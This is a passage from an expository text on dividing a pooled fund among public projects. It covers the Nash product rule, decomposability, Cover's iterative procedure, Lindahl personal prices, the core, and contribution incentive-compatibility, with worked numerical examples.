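- Project a scores 1/1.5 + 1/3 = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.
- Project b scores 0/1.5 + 3/3 = 1.

If the contributors pay 3 and 1 and the whole pool goes to project a, each contributor's utility is 4. Project a then scores 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 and project b scores 3/4, so b gets nothing.

### Whose money goes where

A distribution is decomposable if it can be reached without sending any contributor's money to a project that contributor finds unacceptable. This matters to a company that has to justify a payment to its board. It matters even more if there is no common account and the organiser can only recommend where each contributor sends its money, because a contributor would probably ignore advice to fund something it doesn't value.

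Brandl and colleagues proved that the Nash product rule always gives a decomposable distribution. Their proof constructs the assignment. Let contributor i's payment to project x be

δᵢ(x) = Cᵢ × δ(x)uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(δ).

1. Contributor i's payments add up to Cᵢ, because the values δ(x)uᵢ(x) add up to uᵢ(δ).
2. It pays nothing to an unacceptable project, because uᵢ(x) is then zero.
3. The payments to project x add up to δ(x) times the project's score. The score of a funded project is 1, so these payments add up to δ(x). An unfunded project receives nothing on either side.

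Each contributor thus splits its money among the projects in proportion to the utility it gets from each. In the example, contributor 1 gets all its utility from a, so its whole dollar goes there. Contributor 2 gets a utility of 1.5 from each of a and b, so it pays 50 cents to each. Together they pay $1.50 to a and $0.50 to b. A contributor can work out its own payments from the announced distribution and its own values, without knowing anyone else's values.

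Brandl and colleagues proved that a distribution is decomposable if and only if, for every group of contributors, the projects acceptable to at least one member together receive at least as much as the group paid in. This condition lets us test a distribution without finding the assignment. In the example, it requires only that a get at least 1, so the equal split and the distribution that gives everything to a are decomposable too.

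No efficient rule can guarantee that each contributor's money goes only to its favourite projects, though contributor 2 might object to spending half its dollar on a project it values at a third of its favourite. Suppose two contributors with a dollar each have different favourites, each worth 1.2 per dollar to its supporter and nothing to the other contributor. Both value a third project at 1 per dollar. Each contributor gets a utility of 1.2 if the money goes to the favourites, but 2 if it all goes to the third project. The Nash product rule selects the third project, which scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 against 1.2/2 = 0.6 for each favourite.

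### Finding the distribution step by step

An organiser can work out the division between two projects with a little calculus, and among twenty with standard optimisation software or a simple procedure that repeats the personal split in rounds. The procedure starts from any distribution that gives every project some money. In each round, every contributor works out what fraction of its utility came from each project under the last distribution, then divides its own payment in the same proportions. These payments add up to the next distribution.

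Suppose the first distribution in the example gives $1 to each project. Contributor 1 always puts its dollar into a. Contributor 2 has a utility of 4, of which 1 comes from a and 3 from b, so it pays 25 cents to a and 75 cents to b. The new distribution is $1.25 to a and $0.75 to b. Contributor 2's utility is now 3.5, of which 1.25 comes from a, so in the next round it pays about 36 cents to a.

| Round | To a | To b | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Product |
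|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.375 |
| 2 | 1.357 | 0.643 | 1.357 | 3.286 | 4.459 |
| 3 | 1.413 | 0.587 | 1.413 | 3.174 | 4.485 |
| 10 | 1.496 | 0.504 | 1.496 | 3.009 | 4.500 |

Each round multiplies a project's funding by its score. At the start, project a scores 1.25 and project b scores 0.75, so money moves from b to a until both score 1. A project with no money would never get any, so every project must begin with some.

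The information theorist Thomas Cover published this procedure in 1984 as a way to choose a portfolio of stocks. The stocks correspond to projects and the possible market outcomes to contributors, with each outcome's probability proportional to the matching contributor's payment. An investor maximising the expected logarithm of returns then faces the same mathematical problem as the organiser of a fund. Brandl and colleagues adapted Cover's proof to show that the product never falls from one round to the next and approaches its maximum. If only one distribution has the highest product, the amounts approach it.

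The organiser can stop at any round and know how far the product could be from the best possible. If the highest score is M, the best possible product is at most the current product multiplied by M raised to the power of the pool. After round 3, the highest score is about 1.023 and the pool is 2, so the best possible product is at most about 4.6% higher than the current one (the true gap is 0.3%). Every distribution after the first is decomposable, so stopping early doesn't put anyone's money into a project they find unacceptable.

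How many rounds the procedure needs was an open question for almost forty years. Kroer and Peters (2026), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, proved that after t rounds the sum of logarithms is within

pool × ln(m)/t

of its maximum, where m is the number of projects. Renbo Zhao had obtained the same bound in 2023 by a different route. It applies when each contributor begins by dividing its money equally among its acceptable projects. (In the example, that start happens to be the right answer already.) With 20 projects, 300 rounds are enough to bring the contributors' average utility within 1% of the best possible, if the average is a geometric mean weighted by payments. The number of contributors makes no difference. The bound is for the worst case, and the procedure usually does much better. In the example, the error in the amounts eventually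 shrinks by a third in each round.

Kroer and Peters also explain why such a simple procedure works so well. They treat the personal payments δᵢ(x) as the things to choose, and maximise

Σ δᵢ(x) × ln uᵢ(x) + Σ δᵢ(x) × ln(δ(x)/δᵢ(x)),

where both sums run over all contributors and their acceptable projects. The first sum is larger when contributors pay for projects they value highly. The second is larger when they pay for projects that others also fund, since δ(x)/δᵢ(x) is the project's total funding per dollar from contributor i. At the solution to the example, the two sums come to about 0.55 and 0.95. Together they equal ln 4.5, the logarithm of the highest product. Cover's rounds turn out to be mirror descent, a standard method of step-by-step optimisation, applied to this problem.

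The contributors could run the procedure themselves, with an organiser who only announces totals. They would not have to reveal their values, but no one could check that they were dividing their money as the procedure requires.

### Awkward amounts and ties

Even simple preferences can lead to amounts that no fraction can express exactly. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four contributors who each pay 1 and either approve a project or don't. By symmetry a and b get the same amount, x, which leaves 4 − 2x for c. The product of the four utilities is then

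2x × (4 − x)² × (4 − 2x),

and it is highest at x = (7 − √17)/4, or about 0.72. The contributors' payments follow from their utilities:

| Contributor | Approves | Pays to a | Pays to b | Pays to c | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 1.44 |
| 2 | a and c | 0.22 | – | 0.78 | 3.28 |
| 3 | b and c | – | 0.22 | 0.78 | 3.28 |
| 4 | c | – | – | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Total | | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.56 | |

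A computer can only approximate such amounts, but it can do so to the nearest cent, so this has no practical importance.

In this example, the Nash product rule gives 64% of the pool to c, which three of the four contributors approve. Giving c everything would maximise the sum of utilities but leave contributor 1 with nothing. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) proves that if all members of a group approve some common project, the share of the pool going to projects a member approves, averaged across the group, is at least the group's share of the pool. Contributors 2, 3 and 4, who all approve c, paid 75% of the pool, and their average utility is 3.04 out of 4, or 76%.

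Sometimes several distributions share the highest product. Suppose four contributors each pay 1. The first approves projects a and c, the second a and d, the third b and c, and the fourth b and d. Giving 2 each to a and b gives everyone a utility of 2. So does giving 2 each to c and d, or any mixture of these two distributions.

Tied distributions always give each contributor the same utility. If two of them gave some contributor different utilities, a distribution halfway between them would give each contributor the average of its two utilities. The logarithm of the average of two different numbers is higher than the average of their logarithms, so the halfway distribution would have a higher product than either. That is impossible, because tied distributions already have the highest product. Contributors therefore have no reason to care how the organiser breaks a tie. The people who work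 on the projects do, since in this case a and b could get the whole pool or nothing. Cover's procedure is a reasonable way to break the tie. If it starts from equal amounts, it stays there and gives 1 to each project.

### Could a different rule do the same?

The Nash product rule isn't the only rule that is efficient and decomposable. An organiser could find the Nash distribution and let each contributor give all its money to its favourite among the projects that distribution funds. Brandl and colleagues point out that the result is always efficient and decomposable. In the two-contributor example, this rule gives 1 to each project. Brandl and colleagues call such rules artificial, but contributor 2 might not object, since its utility would rise from 3 to 4.

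Two results show which further assumptions leave only the Nash product rule. One comes from a 2002 draft of *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (2003), by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong. It assumes that the organiser maximises a sum of the form

C₁ × f(u₁) + C₂ × f(u₂) + … + Cₙ × f(uₙ)

for some increasing function f with diminishing returns. It also assumes unanimous fair share, which requires that a group of contributors with identical preferences see at least as much money go to its acceptable projects as it paid in. The draft proved that only the logarithm meets this requirement. The authors worked with contributors who simply like or dislike each project, but Brandl and colleagues note that the result extends to graded values.

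The two contributors from the start of this section show why. They paid $3 million and $1 million and had no projects in common, so unanimous fair share requires that their projects get exactly those amounts.

| Function f | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of u | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| Logarithm of u | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| −1/u | 2.54 | 1.46 |

The square root gives the small contributor's project less than that contributor paid in, and −1/u does the same to the large contributor's project. In general, the best division between two such contributors satisfies C₁ × f′(δ(A)) = C₂ × f′(δ(B)), where f′ is the derivative of f. If the projects must receive C₁ and C₂ whatever those payments are, then u × f′(u) must be the same for every u. Only the logarithm and its rescaled versions have this property.

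Aziz and colleagues found that the logarithm is also the only choice of f for which the rule treats camps of contributors with no acceptable projects in common as if each had its own fund. The Nash product rule gives each camp's projects what that camp paid in, and changes of mind in one camp don't affect how another camp's money is divided.

The second result comes from a 2014 study by Ani Guerdjikova and Klaus Nehring of how to weigh sources of information that may overlap. Brandl and colleagues explain that it translates into a characterisation of the Nash product rule for contributors who either like or dislike each project. Its conditions include continuity (small changes in the input should not make the result jump), reinforcement (roughly, if two groups would each choose the same distribution on their own, they should also choose it together), and a fairness condition for groups that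 is weaker than decomposability. It doesn't assume that the organiser maximises a sum.

Both results assume that the rule has a particular form, which contributors have no obvious reason to insist on. A company may well demand that its money not go to projects it considers useless, but it is unlikely to care whether the organiser's formula is a sum. Brandl and colleagues think it plausible that the Nash product rule is the only one that is efficient and gives a strong incentive to contribute. They know of no other rule that has both properties regardless of the number of projects, but they could not prove that none exists.

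Assuming that the organiser maximises a sum also excludes the conditional utilitarian rule, a serious alternative to the Nash product rule. Under this rule, each contributor's money goes to whichever of their approved projects has the most support from the other contributors, and is split equally if several tie. In the example with four contributors, this gives 0.5 each to a and b and 3 to c. The rule is decomposable and easy to compute and explain, and contributors gain nothing by misstating what they approve. Aziz and colleagues compared the two rules on randomly generated preferences, with 3 to 20 contributors and as many projects. On average, the conditional utilitarian rule reached 91% to 99.5% of the highest possible sum of utilities, and the Nash product rule reached 88% to 98%.

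Inefficiency, the usual objection to the conditional utilitarian rule, can occur only with at least five contributors and four projects. With five contributors who pay equal amounts, no other distribution could raise everyone's utility by more than about 8%. The efficiency of the Nash product rule is therefore at most a small advantage for a fund with only a few members who give yes-or-no answers. The stronger reasons to prefer it there are that it can use graded values and that it protects groups whose preferences only partly overlap. In the four-contributor example, contributor 1 gets back only its own dollar under the conditional utilitarian rule, compared with 1.44 under the Nash product rule.

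## How are Lindahl's personal prices connected with the product of utilities?

The Nash product rule uses the contributors' values to find a distribution, from which we can calculate each contributor's share of every project's cost. In 1919, three decades before Nash, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl started instead with the cost shares and asked which ones would lead everyone to want the same spending. For a fixed pool and linear utility, the two approaches give the same distribution.

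### Lindahl's two taxpayers

In *Just Taxation* (Lindahl, 1958, in English translation), Lindahl imagines two groups of taxpayers, A, who are relatively well-to-do, and B, who are relatively poor, deciding how much to spend on public goods and how to divide the cost. If A pays 60 cents of every dollar, B can have a dollar's worth of public goods for 40 cents. Each group's willingness to pay is therefore like an offer to sell the other public goods at a discount. *Axiomatization of ratio equilibria in public good economies* (van den Nouweland, Tijs and Wooders, 2002) reproduces Lindahl's diagram of how much spending each group would approve at every division of the cost. The two curves cross at the only division where both groups approve the same amount.

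Suppose, with invented figures, that public spending of G million dollars is worth 30·ln(G) million to A and 10·ln(G) million to B. If A pays a share s of the cost and B pays the rest, A wants more spending until 30/G = s, and B wants more until 10/G = 1 − s.

| A's share of the cost | B's share of the cost | Spending A wants | Spending B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 20 |
| 75% | 25% | 40 | 40 |
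| 90% | 10% | 33 | 100 |

At shares of 75% and 25%, both want to spend $40 million, which is also the efficient amount by Samuelson's condition, since 30/40 + 10/40 = 1. *Kant and Lindahl* (Roemer and Silvestre, 2023) describes both Lindahl's theory and the earlier work of his teacher, Knut Wicksell, as analyses of negotiation in parliament. Both sides can accept the shares, so neither has to be outvoted.

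### The incentive to understate

Economists long regarded Lindahl's solution as a useful ideal that nobody could put into practice, because it rewards parties for understating what they want, as with the four developers. In the example with two groups of taxpayers, A has a net gain of $80.7 million if it reports honestly. If A claimed that the spending was worth only 20·ln(G), the total would fall to $30 million, but A's bill would fall from $30 million to $20 million and its net gain would rise to $82.0 million. B would do best to claim no interest at all. If each makes the report that is best for it given the other's, A alone pays for $30 million of public goods, just as it would if there were no scheme and each gave what it liked.

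Each of Lindahl's prices has a single buyer, who has every reason to try to influence it, whereas one shopper's purchases hardly affect the price of bread. Around 1980, Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker designed procedures in which self-interested parties should still reach Lindahl's solution. Laboratory tests of such procedures have had mixed results at best, with some groups settling down slowly or not at all.

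### From cost shares to personal prices

Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, gave the idea the form that most economists now use. Each party faces its own price for each public good, and at these prices all parties ask for the same quantities. For a pool, let pᵢ(x) be what contributor i is charged for each dollar that goes to project x. In the version that Kroer and Peters use, a distribution δ and a set of personal prices form a Lindahl equilibrium if they meet three conditions:

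- Every contributor can afford δ at its own prices, so that Σₓ pᵢ(x) × δ(x) is at most Cᵢ.
- No other distribution that a contributor could afford at its own prices would give it a higher utility.
- The contributors' prices for a project add up to 1 if the project is funded, and to at most 1 if it isn't.

Under the third condition, the charges exactly cover the cost of every funded project, and no unfunded project would bring in more than it costs.

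Nouweland (2015), in *Lindahl and Equilibrium*, shows that in Lindahl's own idea parties pay shares of the total cost, whereas under the modern definition they pay a price per unit. His idea is closer to the "ratio equilibrium" that Mamoru Kaneko defined in 1977. Van den Nouweland, Tijs and Wooders proved that Kaneko's version is the only one with three properties, the most distinctive of which is consistency. Consistency means that if some parties accept their shares and leave the talks, those who remain have no reason to change the amount of spending or their own shares. Van den Nouweland and Wooders (2011), in *Share Equilibrium in Local Public Good Economies*, note that Kaneko's definition and the modern one give the same outcomes when each further unit of a public good costs the same as the last. This is always true of a pool, where a unit of a project is a dollar spent on it.

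A more important change is that the pool has a fixed size. Lindahl's taxpayers decide how much to spend as well as who pays, and in Foley's economy the parties can also spend their money on private goods. Kroer and Peters take the payments as given, and contributors can't spend that money outside the pool. A Lindahl equilibrium in this narrower sense therefore determines only where the money goes.

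### The prices behind the Nash product

Brandon Fain, Ashish Goel and Kamesh Munagala proved in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) that, with linear utility and no limit on what a project can receive, a distribution is a Lindahl equilibrium if and only if it has the highest Nash product. The proof that Kroer and Peters give takes the prices from the condition for the highest product, under which every funded project scores exactly 1 and every other project at most 1. A project's score is a sum with one term for each contributor. Let that term be the contributor's personal price:

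pᵢ(x) = Cᵢ × uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(δ)

1. The prices for a project add up to its score, so the third condition holds.
2. At these prices, δ costs contributor i exactly Cᵢ, because the values δ(x) × uᵢ(x) add up to uᵢ(δ).
3. Each dollar that contributor i spends on an acceptable project buys it uᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x) = uᵢ(δ)/Cᵢ of utility. This is the same for every such project, so no way of spending Cᵢ can give it more than uᵢ(δ).

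The argument also works in reverse. In a Lindahl equilibrium, contributors pay only for projects that give them the most utility per dollar, so a contributor's prices for the funded projects must be proportional to the values it puts on them. Since the contributor spends its whole payment, those prices must be the ones in the formula. Its prices for unfunded projects must be at least as high as in the formula, or it would ask for those projects instead. Every funded project then scores 1 and every other project at most 1, so the product is at its highest.

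In the example with two contributors who each pay $1, the first values only project a, at 1 per dollar. The second values a at 1 and b at 3. The Nash product rule gives them utilities of 1.5 and 3, so the prices are:

| Project | Funding | Price to contributor 1 | Price to contributor 2 | Sum of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.50 | 1/1.5 = 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| b | 0.50 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |

A personal price is therefore also a share of the cost, as in Lindahl's original proposal. Multiplying it by the project's funding gives the same payment, δᵢ(x), that was used to show that the distribution is decomposable.

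The prices also show what is wrong with the alternatives. If each project received $1, contributor 1 would spend its whole dollar on a and so pay the full price for it. Project a would then be free for contributor 2, who would ask for more of it without limit. If a received the whole $2, contributor 2 would pay $1 for a utility of 2. But its price for b could be at most 1, so it could get a utility of 3 by asking for b instead.

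An organiser could not find the distribution just by announcing the right prices and waiting for requests. At a price of 1/3 for a and 1 for b, contributor 2 gets a utility of 3 whether they request $3 for a, $1 for b, or the chosen distribution. Everyone is content with the chosen distribution at these prices, but some may request another that they like just as much. The organiser still has to maximise the product, which requires knowing the contributors' values.

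Contributors can misstate those values, as they can under Lindahl's scheme. Fixing the payments in advance removes the incentive to claim a low value in order to pay less, but a contributor can still do so to get more of the pool spent on the projects they prefer. If contributor 2 claimed to have no interest in a, the rule would give $1 to each project, and contributor 2's true utility would rise from 3 to 4.

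The equivalence does provide a way to show that an equilibrium exists and to find one. Foley proved existence with a fixed-point theorem, which gives no practical way to find an equilibrium, and the proof requires every party to value every public good. Some distribution always has the highest Nash product, even if contributors value some projects at zero, and standard methods can find it.

### What a group can count on

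A distribution is in the core if no group of contributors could take out the money it paid in and spend it to make at least one member better off and none worse off. Foley proved that Lindahl equilibria are in the core in a slightly weaker sense: no group could make all its members better off. Kroer and Peters prove the full version for a pool without funding caps. Suppose a group paid in $30 million and had a plan for that money that would make at least one member better off and none worse off.

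1. A member who would be better off under the plan must be unable to afford it at its personal prices. Otherwise δ would not have been its best choice.
2. For every other member, the plan must cost at least what that member paid in. If it cost less, the member could spend what was left over on an acceptable project and do better than under δ.
3. The members' combined bill for the plan would therefore be more than $30 million.
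4. But the prices for any project add up to at most 1 across all contributors, so no group's combined bill can exceed what the plan spends, which is $30 million. There can be no such plan.

For all contributors together, this means the distribution is efficient. For a single contributor, it means that the contributor gets at least as much utility as its own payment would have bought if spent entirely on its favourite project.

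Like decomposability, the core guarantees every group that the projects acceptable to at least one of its members together receive at least as much money as the group paid in. If a group paid in $30 million and those projects received only $25 million, the group could withdraw its money, fund them exactly as before and have $5 million left to add to them.

This protection against being outvoted is probably the strongest argument for the rule in a fund whose members disagree, but other distributions offer it too. In the example, contributor 1 must get a utility of at least 1 and contributor 2 at least 3, so the core contains every distribution that gives between $1 and $1.50 to project a. The Nash product rule selects the end of that range that contributor 1 likes best. In markets for private goods, the core shrinks towards the market equilibrium as the number of traders grows. Thomas Muench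 showed by example in 1972 that this need not happen with public goods.

The definition of the core also assumes that a group that withdraws its money gets nothing from what the others fund, although public goods benefit outsiders too. For example, Contributor 2 would have a utility of 4 instead of 3 if it left and each contributor funded its own favourite. A division in the core therefore respects what each group paid, but some groups may still prefer to leave.

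### Lindahl equilibrium as a bargain

Lindahl described a negotiation, but personal prices look more like a market. *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2025) connects the two. An earlier version covered only members with equal budgets. The final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in March 2026, allows unequal budgets, which is necessary for a fund whose members pay different amounts.

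In their model, an organisation must choose one of several plans, such as ways of allocating office space, and can't use cash to compensate members who dislike the result. Each member receives a budget of token money, which has no other use. Each also faces a personal price for each plan. Members can ask for a lottery over the plans, and the organisation picks the lottery that brings in the most token money. In equilibrium, that lottery is also every member's best affordable choice. A 75% chance of a plan corresponds to 75% of a pool going to a project.

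Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the utilities that can arise in such an equilibrium are exactly those in what they call the weighted Nash bargaining set. This set includes the outcome with the highest weighted product of gains, and usually others. We can find the others by replacing the real bargaining problem with a more favourable one. Every outcome of the new problem must be at least as good for everyone as some outcome of the real one, and for every real outcome there must be a new one that is at least as good for everyone. If Nash's solution to the new problem is also possible in the real one, it belongs to the set.

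For the two-contributor pool, this amounts to changing contributor 2's fallback. Even if the whole $2 went to a, contributor 2 would have a utility of 2, so it could argue that only what it gets above 2 should count as a gain. With x for the amount that goes to a, the product would then be

x × (6 − 2x − 2) = x(4 − 2x),

which is highest at x = 1, the equal split. With a fallback of zero, the highest product is at x = 1.5. Fallbacks between 0 and 2 give every amount in between, and together these distributions make up the whole set. With two contributors, the set always coincides with the core, adapted to token money. With more, the core usually contains other distributions too.

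The equal split failed as a Lindahl equilibrium under Foley's definition because contributor 2, who would get a for free, would ask for an unlimited amount of it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so contributor 2 can't ask for more than the whole pool. It buys as much b as it can afford, takes a for the rest of the pool, and is content with the equal split. The exact match between Lindahl equilibrium and the Nash product therefore depends on letting contributors ask for more money than the pool contains, which is odd when everyone knows the fund's size. If they can't, personal prices still support the Nash product rule, but they also support distributions that contributor 2 would prefer.

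The choice doesn't arise if contributors only say which projects they approve. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that there is then only one set of equilibrium utilities, the one with the highest Nash product. An organiser who collects graded values needs another reason for setting the fallback at zero, such as avoiding arguments about what each contributor could count on anyway.

Gul and Pesendorfer's account also gives the exponents a clear meaning. If the members all want a single prize that only one of them can have, the only solution is a lottery in which each member's chance of winning equals its share of the token money. Setting the budgets is in effect deciding how to treat members whose interests are completely opposed, and their axioms extend that decision to all other cases. Using payments as exponents in a pool means deciding that contributors with nothing in common should each control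 the money they paid in.

### The same product in ordinary markets

The product of utilities had already appeared in the theory of private goods. In *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (1959), a paper about racetrack betting, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale studied what amounts to a market in which buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods. If utilities are linear, the market equilibrium maximises the product of the buyers' utilities, each raised to the power of that buyer's budget.

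Suppose the two contributors were instead buyers with $1 each, and one unit of a and one unit of b were for sale. Buyer 1 would buy all of a for $1, and buyer 2 would buy all of b for $1. If buyer 1 gets an amount x of a and buyer 2 gets everything else, the product of their utilities is x(4 − x), which is highest at x = 1, the most that buyer 1 can have. Buyer 2 then gets no benefit from a, because private goods benefit only the person who has them. With public projects, contributor 2 also benefits from money spent on a, which shifts the distribution towards a.

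| | Private goods in a market | Public projects in a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | The same for every buyer | Different for each contributor |
| Quantities | Different for each buyer | The same for every contributor |
| What has to add up | Buyers' quantities, to the supply | Contributors' prices, to the cost |

In the table, prices and quantities appear to swap roles, and Tao and Zheng (2025) prove in *Fisher Meets Lindahl* that they do. Every Lindahl equilibrium corresponds to an equilibrium in a market for private goods, but the buyers in that market have different preferences from the contributors. If contributors have linear utilities, and so treat projects as substitutes, the corresponding buyers want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

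In the market that matches the example, buyer 1 wants only a, and buyer 2 wants three units of b with every unit of a. Each buyer has $1, and there is one unit of each good. The market clears at prices of $1.50 for a and $0.50 for b. A set of one a and three b then costs $3, so buyer 2 can afford a third of a set, which is 1/3 of a unit of a and one unit of b. Buyer 1 spends its dollar on the remaining 2/3 of a. The market prices are the amounts of funding the Nash product rule gives the projects, and the quantities each buyer gets are that buyer's personal prices.

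Tao and Zheng use this correspondence to apply results from the much larger literature on private goods, including an extension of the equivalence with the Nash product to some non-linear utilities. The correspondence also explains why the rule can produce amounts that can't be written exactly as fractions. If budgets and values are fractions, a market for private goods with linear utilities always has an equilibrium whose amounts are also fractions. A market in which buyers want goods in fixed proportions may not have one, and therefore neither may a pool divided among public projects.

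## What does the rule promise to those who pay in?

Lindahl's personal prices divide a pool of fixed size. In a voluntary fund, each contributor also has to decide whether to pay in another dollar, and that decision depends on what the dollar would achieve. Brandl and colleagues proved that the Nash product rule guarantees a minimum return on every dollar, whatever the other contributors pay. They call this property contribution incentive-compatibility.

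### The minimum return

Let mᵢ be the value that contributor i puts on a dollar for its least-liked acceptable project. A rule is contribution incentive-compatible if paying in ε more dollars always raises contributor i's utility by at least ε × mᵢ:

uᵢ(when i pays Cᵢ + ε) − uᵢ(when i pays Cᵢ) ≥ ε × mᵢ

Brandl and colleagues measure each contributor's utility in units that make mᵢ equal to 1. This choice of units doesn't affect the distribution. The condition then requires that a contributor's utility minus its payment never fall as the payment rises.

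A contributor does best to pay in its whole budget, whatever the others pay, if it values a dollar kept no more than a dollar spent on the acceptable project it likes least. A company that values its own cash more highly may prefer to keep it.

The example with two contributors and two projects shows how the return can vary. Contributor 1 pays $1 and values only project a. Contributor 2 has $1 to spend and values each dollar spent on a at 1 and each dollar spent on b at 3. In the table, a dollar that contributor 2 keeps is worth 1.

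| Contributor 2 pays in | To a | To b | Utility from the pool | Total if it keeps the rest | Total if it gives the rest directly to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Contributor 2's first 50 cents go to a and earn the minimum return of 1 per dollar. Its next 50 cents go to b and earn 3 per dollar. Paying in never leaves it worse off than keeping the money, but it would do better by giving its dollar directly to b instead, for a total of 4.

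The minimum can be very low for a contributor with strong preferences. If a company values its favourite project at 100 per dollar and also lists another that it values at 1, the guaranteed return is 1% of what a direct gift to the favourite would achieve.

Decomposability doesn't imply this guarantee. Suppose an organiser sends each contributor's money to whichever of their approved projects has the fewest supporters. Contributor 1 approves a and b, and contributor 2 approves only a. If only contributor 1 pays in a dollar, the two projects tie and get 50 cents each. If contributor 2 then adds a dollar, it goes to a, but b now has fewer supporters, so contributor 1's whole dollar goes to b. All the money still goes to projects its contributors approve, but a ends up with only 50 cents more than before.

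### Why the guarantee holds

Under the Nash product rule, paying more never lowers a contributor's utility, because a larger payment gives that utility a larger exponent and so more weight in the product. It is much harder to prove that a further dollar raises that utility by at least 1. Brandl and colleagues do this by working out how fast utility must grow. Let T be the size of the pool, C the contributor's payment, and V the contributor's utility per dollar in the pool, so that the contributor's utility is u = T × V.

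1. V never falls as the contributor pays more. If V is already 1 or higher, the old part of the pool stays at least as valuable to the contributor and the new dollar adds at least 1.
2. If V is below 1, some of the pool must be going to projects the contributor doesn't value. Consider a trial change that raises spending on all its acceptable projects by a small fraction t and cuts the others in proportion. Because the old distribution had the highest product, this change costs almost nothing: it lowers the old sum of logarithms by at most ½ × T × V/(1 − V) × t².
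3. If the contributor pays a small extra amount dC, its exponent rises and the trial change also adds dC × t to the sum. The best balance between this gain and the cost is at t = (1 − V)/(V × T) × dC, which raises V by (1 − V)/T × dC.
4. The new best distribution must do at least as well as the trial change. Brandl and colleagues show that V must therefore grow at least as fast as it does in the trial: dV/dC ≥ (1 − V)/T.
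5. Each dollar paid in also adds a dollar to T, so the contributor's utility grows at the rate

du/dC = V + T × dV/dC ≥ V + (1 − V) = 1.

As the payment rises from zero to C, this growth adds up to a gain of at least C. The gain is exactly C if the contributor values only one project, and nobody else values it, because that project then receives exactly what the contributor paid.

### How other rules fall short

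Maximising the sum of utilities sends the whole pool in the example to b. Contributor 1 gets nothing from the pool whether it pays or not, so its dollar is wasted. Maximising the smallest utility fails too. If two contributors pay $3 million and $1 million and approve different projects, each project gets $2 million, and half of every further dollar that either contributor pays would go to the other's project.

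An organiser could split each contribution evenly among the projects its contributor approves. One person's contribution then has no effect on how the others' money is spent, so every dollar adds a full dollar to projects its contributor approves. But even splitting misses chances to cooperate. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* gives an example with two donors who have $1 each. One approves a and b, and the other approves b and c. Even splitting gives each donor a utility of 1.5, but if both paid for b, each would have 2.

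The conditional utilitarian rule, which sends each contributor's money to the most popular of the projects that contributor approves of, avoids that mistake and is contribution incentive-compatible. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can still be inefficient, using an example with five contributors who pay $1 each. The rule gives $3 to project a, $1 to b and 50 cents each to c and d.

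| Contributor | Approves | Utility under the conditional utilitarian rule | Utility under the Nash product rule | Utility if a gets 3.5 and b gets 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | a and d | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | b and c | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | b and d | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | a | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

Moving the money from c and d to a and b would help contributor 5 and hurt nobody. But a would then get more than the $3 its supporters paid, so some of the money would have to come from contributors who don't approve it.

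A more elaborate method, the sequential utilitarian rule, begins the same way, then gradually raises the weight of contributors whose money is still unassigned until another project has the most weighted support. This makes it efficient, but it isn't contribution incentive-compatible. In slides with the same title, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) compare most of the rules in the table below for contributors who only say which projects they approve of.

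| Rule | Efficient | Contribution incentive-compatible | Lying never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of utilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest smallest utility | Yes | No | No |
| Even split of each payment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential utilitarian | Yes | No | No |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a general form of the Groves-Clarke mechanism, uses payments to make reporting truthfully each party's best strategy. Each party reports how much money each option is worth to it. The organiser picks the option with the highest total value after costs and charges each party for the loss its presence causes everyone else.

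The radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Without Bob, the organiser wouldn't build it, because Sally's benefit is 50 less than the cost. With Bob, the organiser builds it, so Bob pays the 50 difference. Sally pays 50 for the same reason, which leaves the organiser 50 short. Brandl and colleagues reject the mechanism for a pool because it usually runs such a deficit and because, like any rule that maximises the sum, it gives contributors too little reason to pay.

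### Compared with what?

Contribution incentive-compatibility compares paying into the pool with staying out while everyone else keeps using it, rather than with having no pool at all. These two alternatives can differ greatly, because someone who stays out still benefits from what the others fund.

Suppose three contributors have $1 each. Each values its own favourite project at 1.9 per dollar, the others' favourites at nothing, and a shared project x at 1 per dollar.

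| | a | b | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contributor 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Contributor 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 1 |

The Nash product rule gives all $3 to x. Contributor 3's utility depends on what it and the others do:

| Situation | Utility of contributor 3 |
|---|---|
| All three pay into the pool | 3 |
| Contributor 3 stays out and keeps its dollar | 2, plus the dollar |
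| Contributor 3 stays out and gives its dollar to c | 3.9 |
| There is no pool and each contributor funds its favourite | 1.9 |

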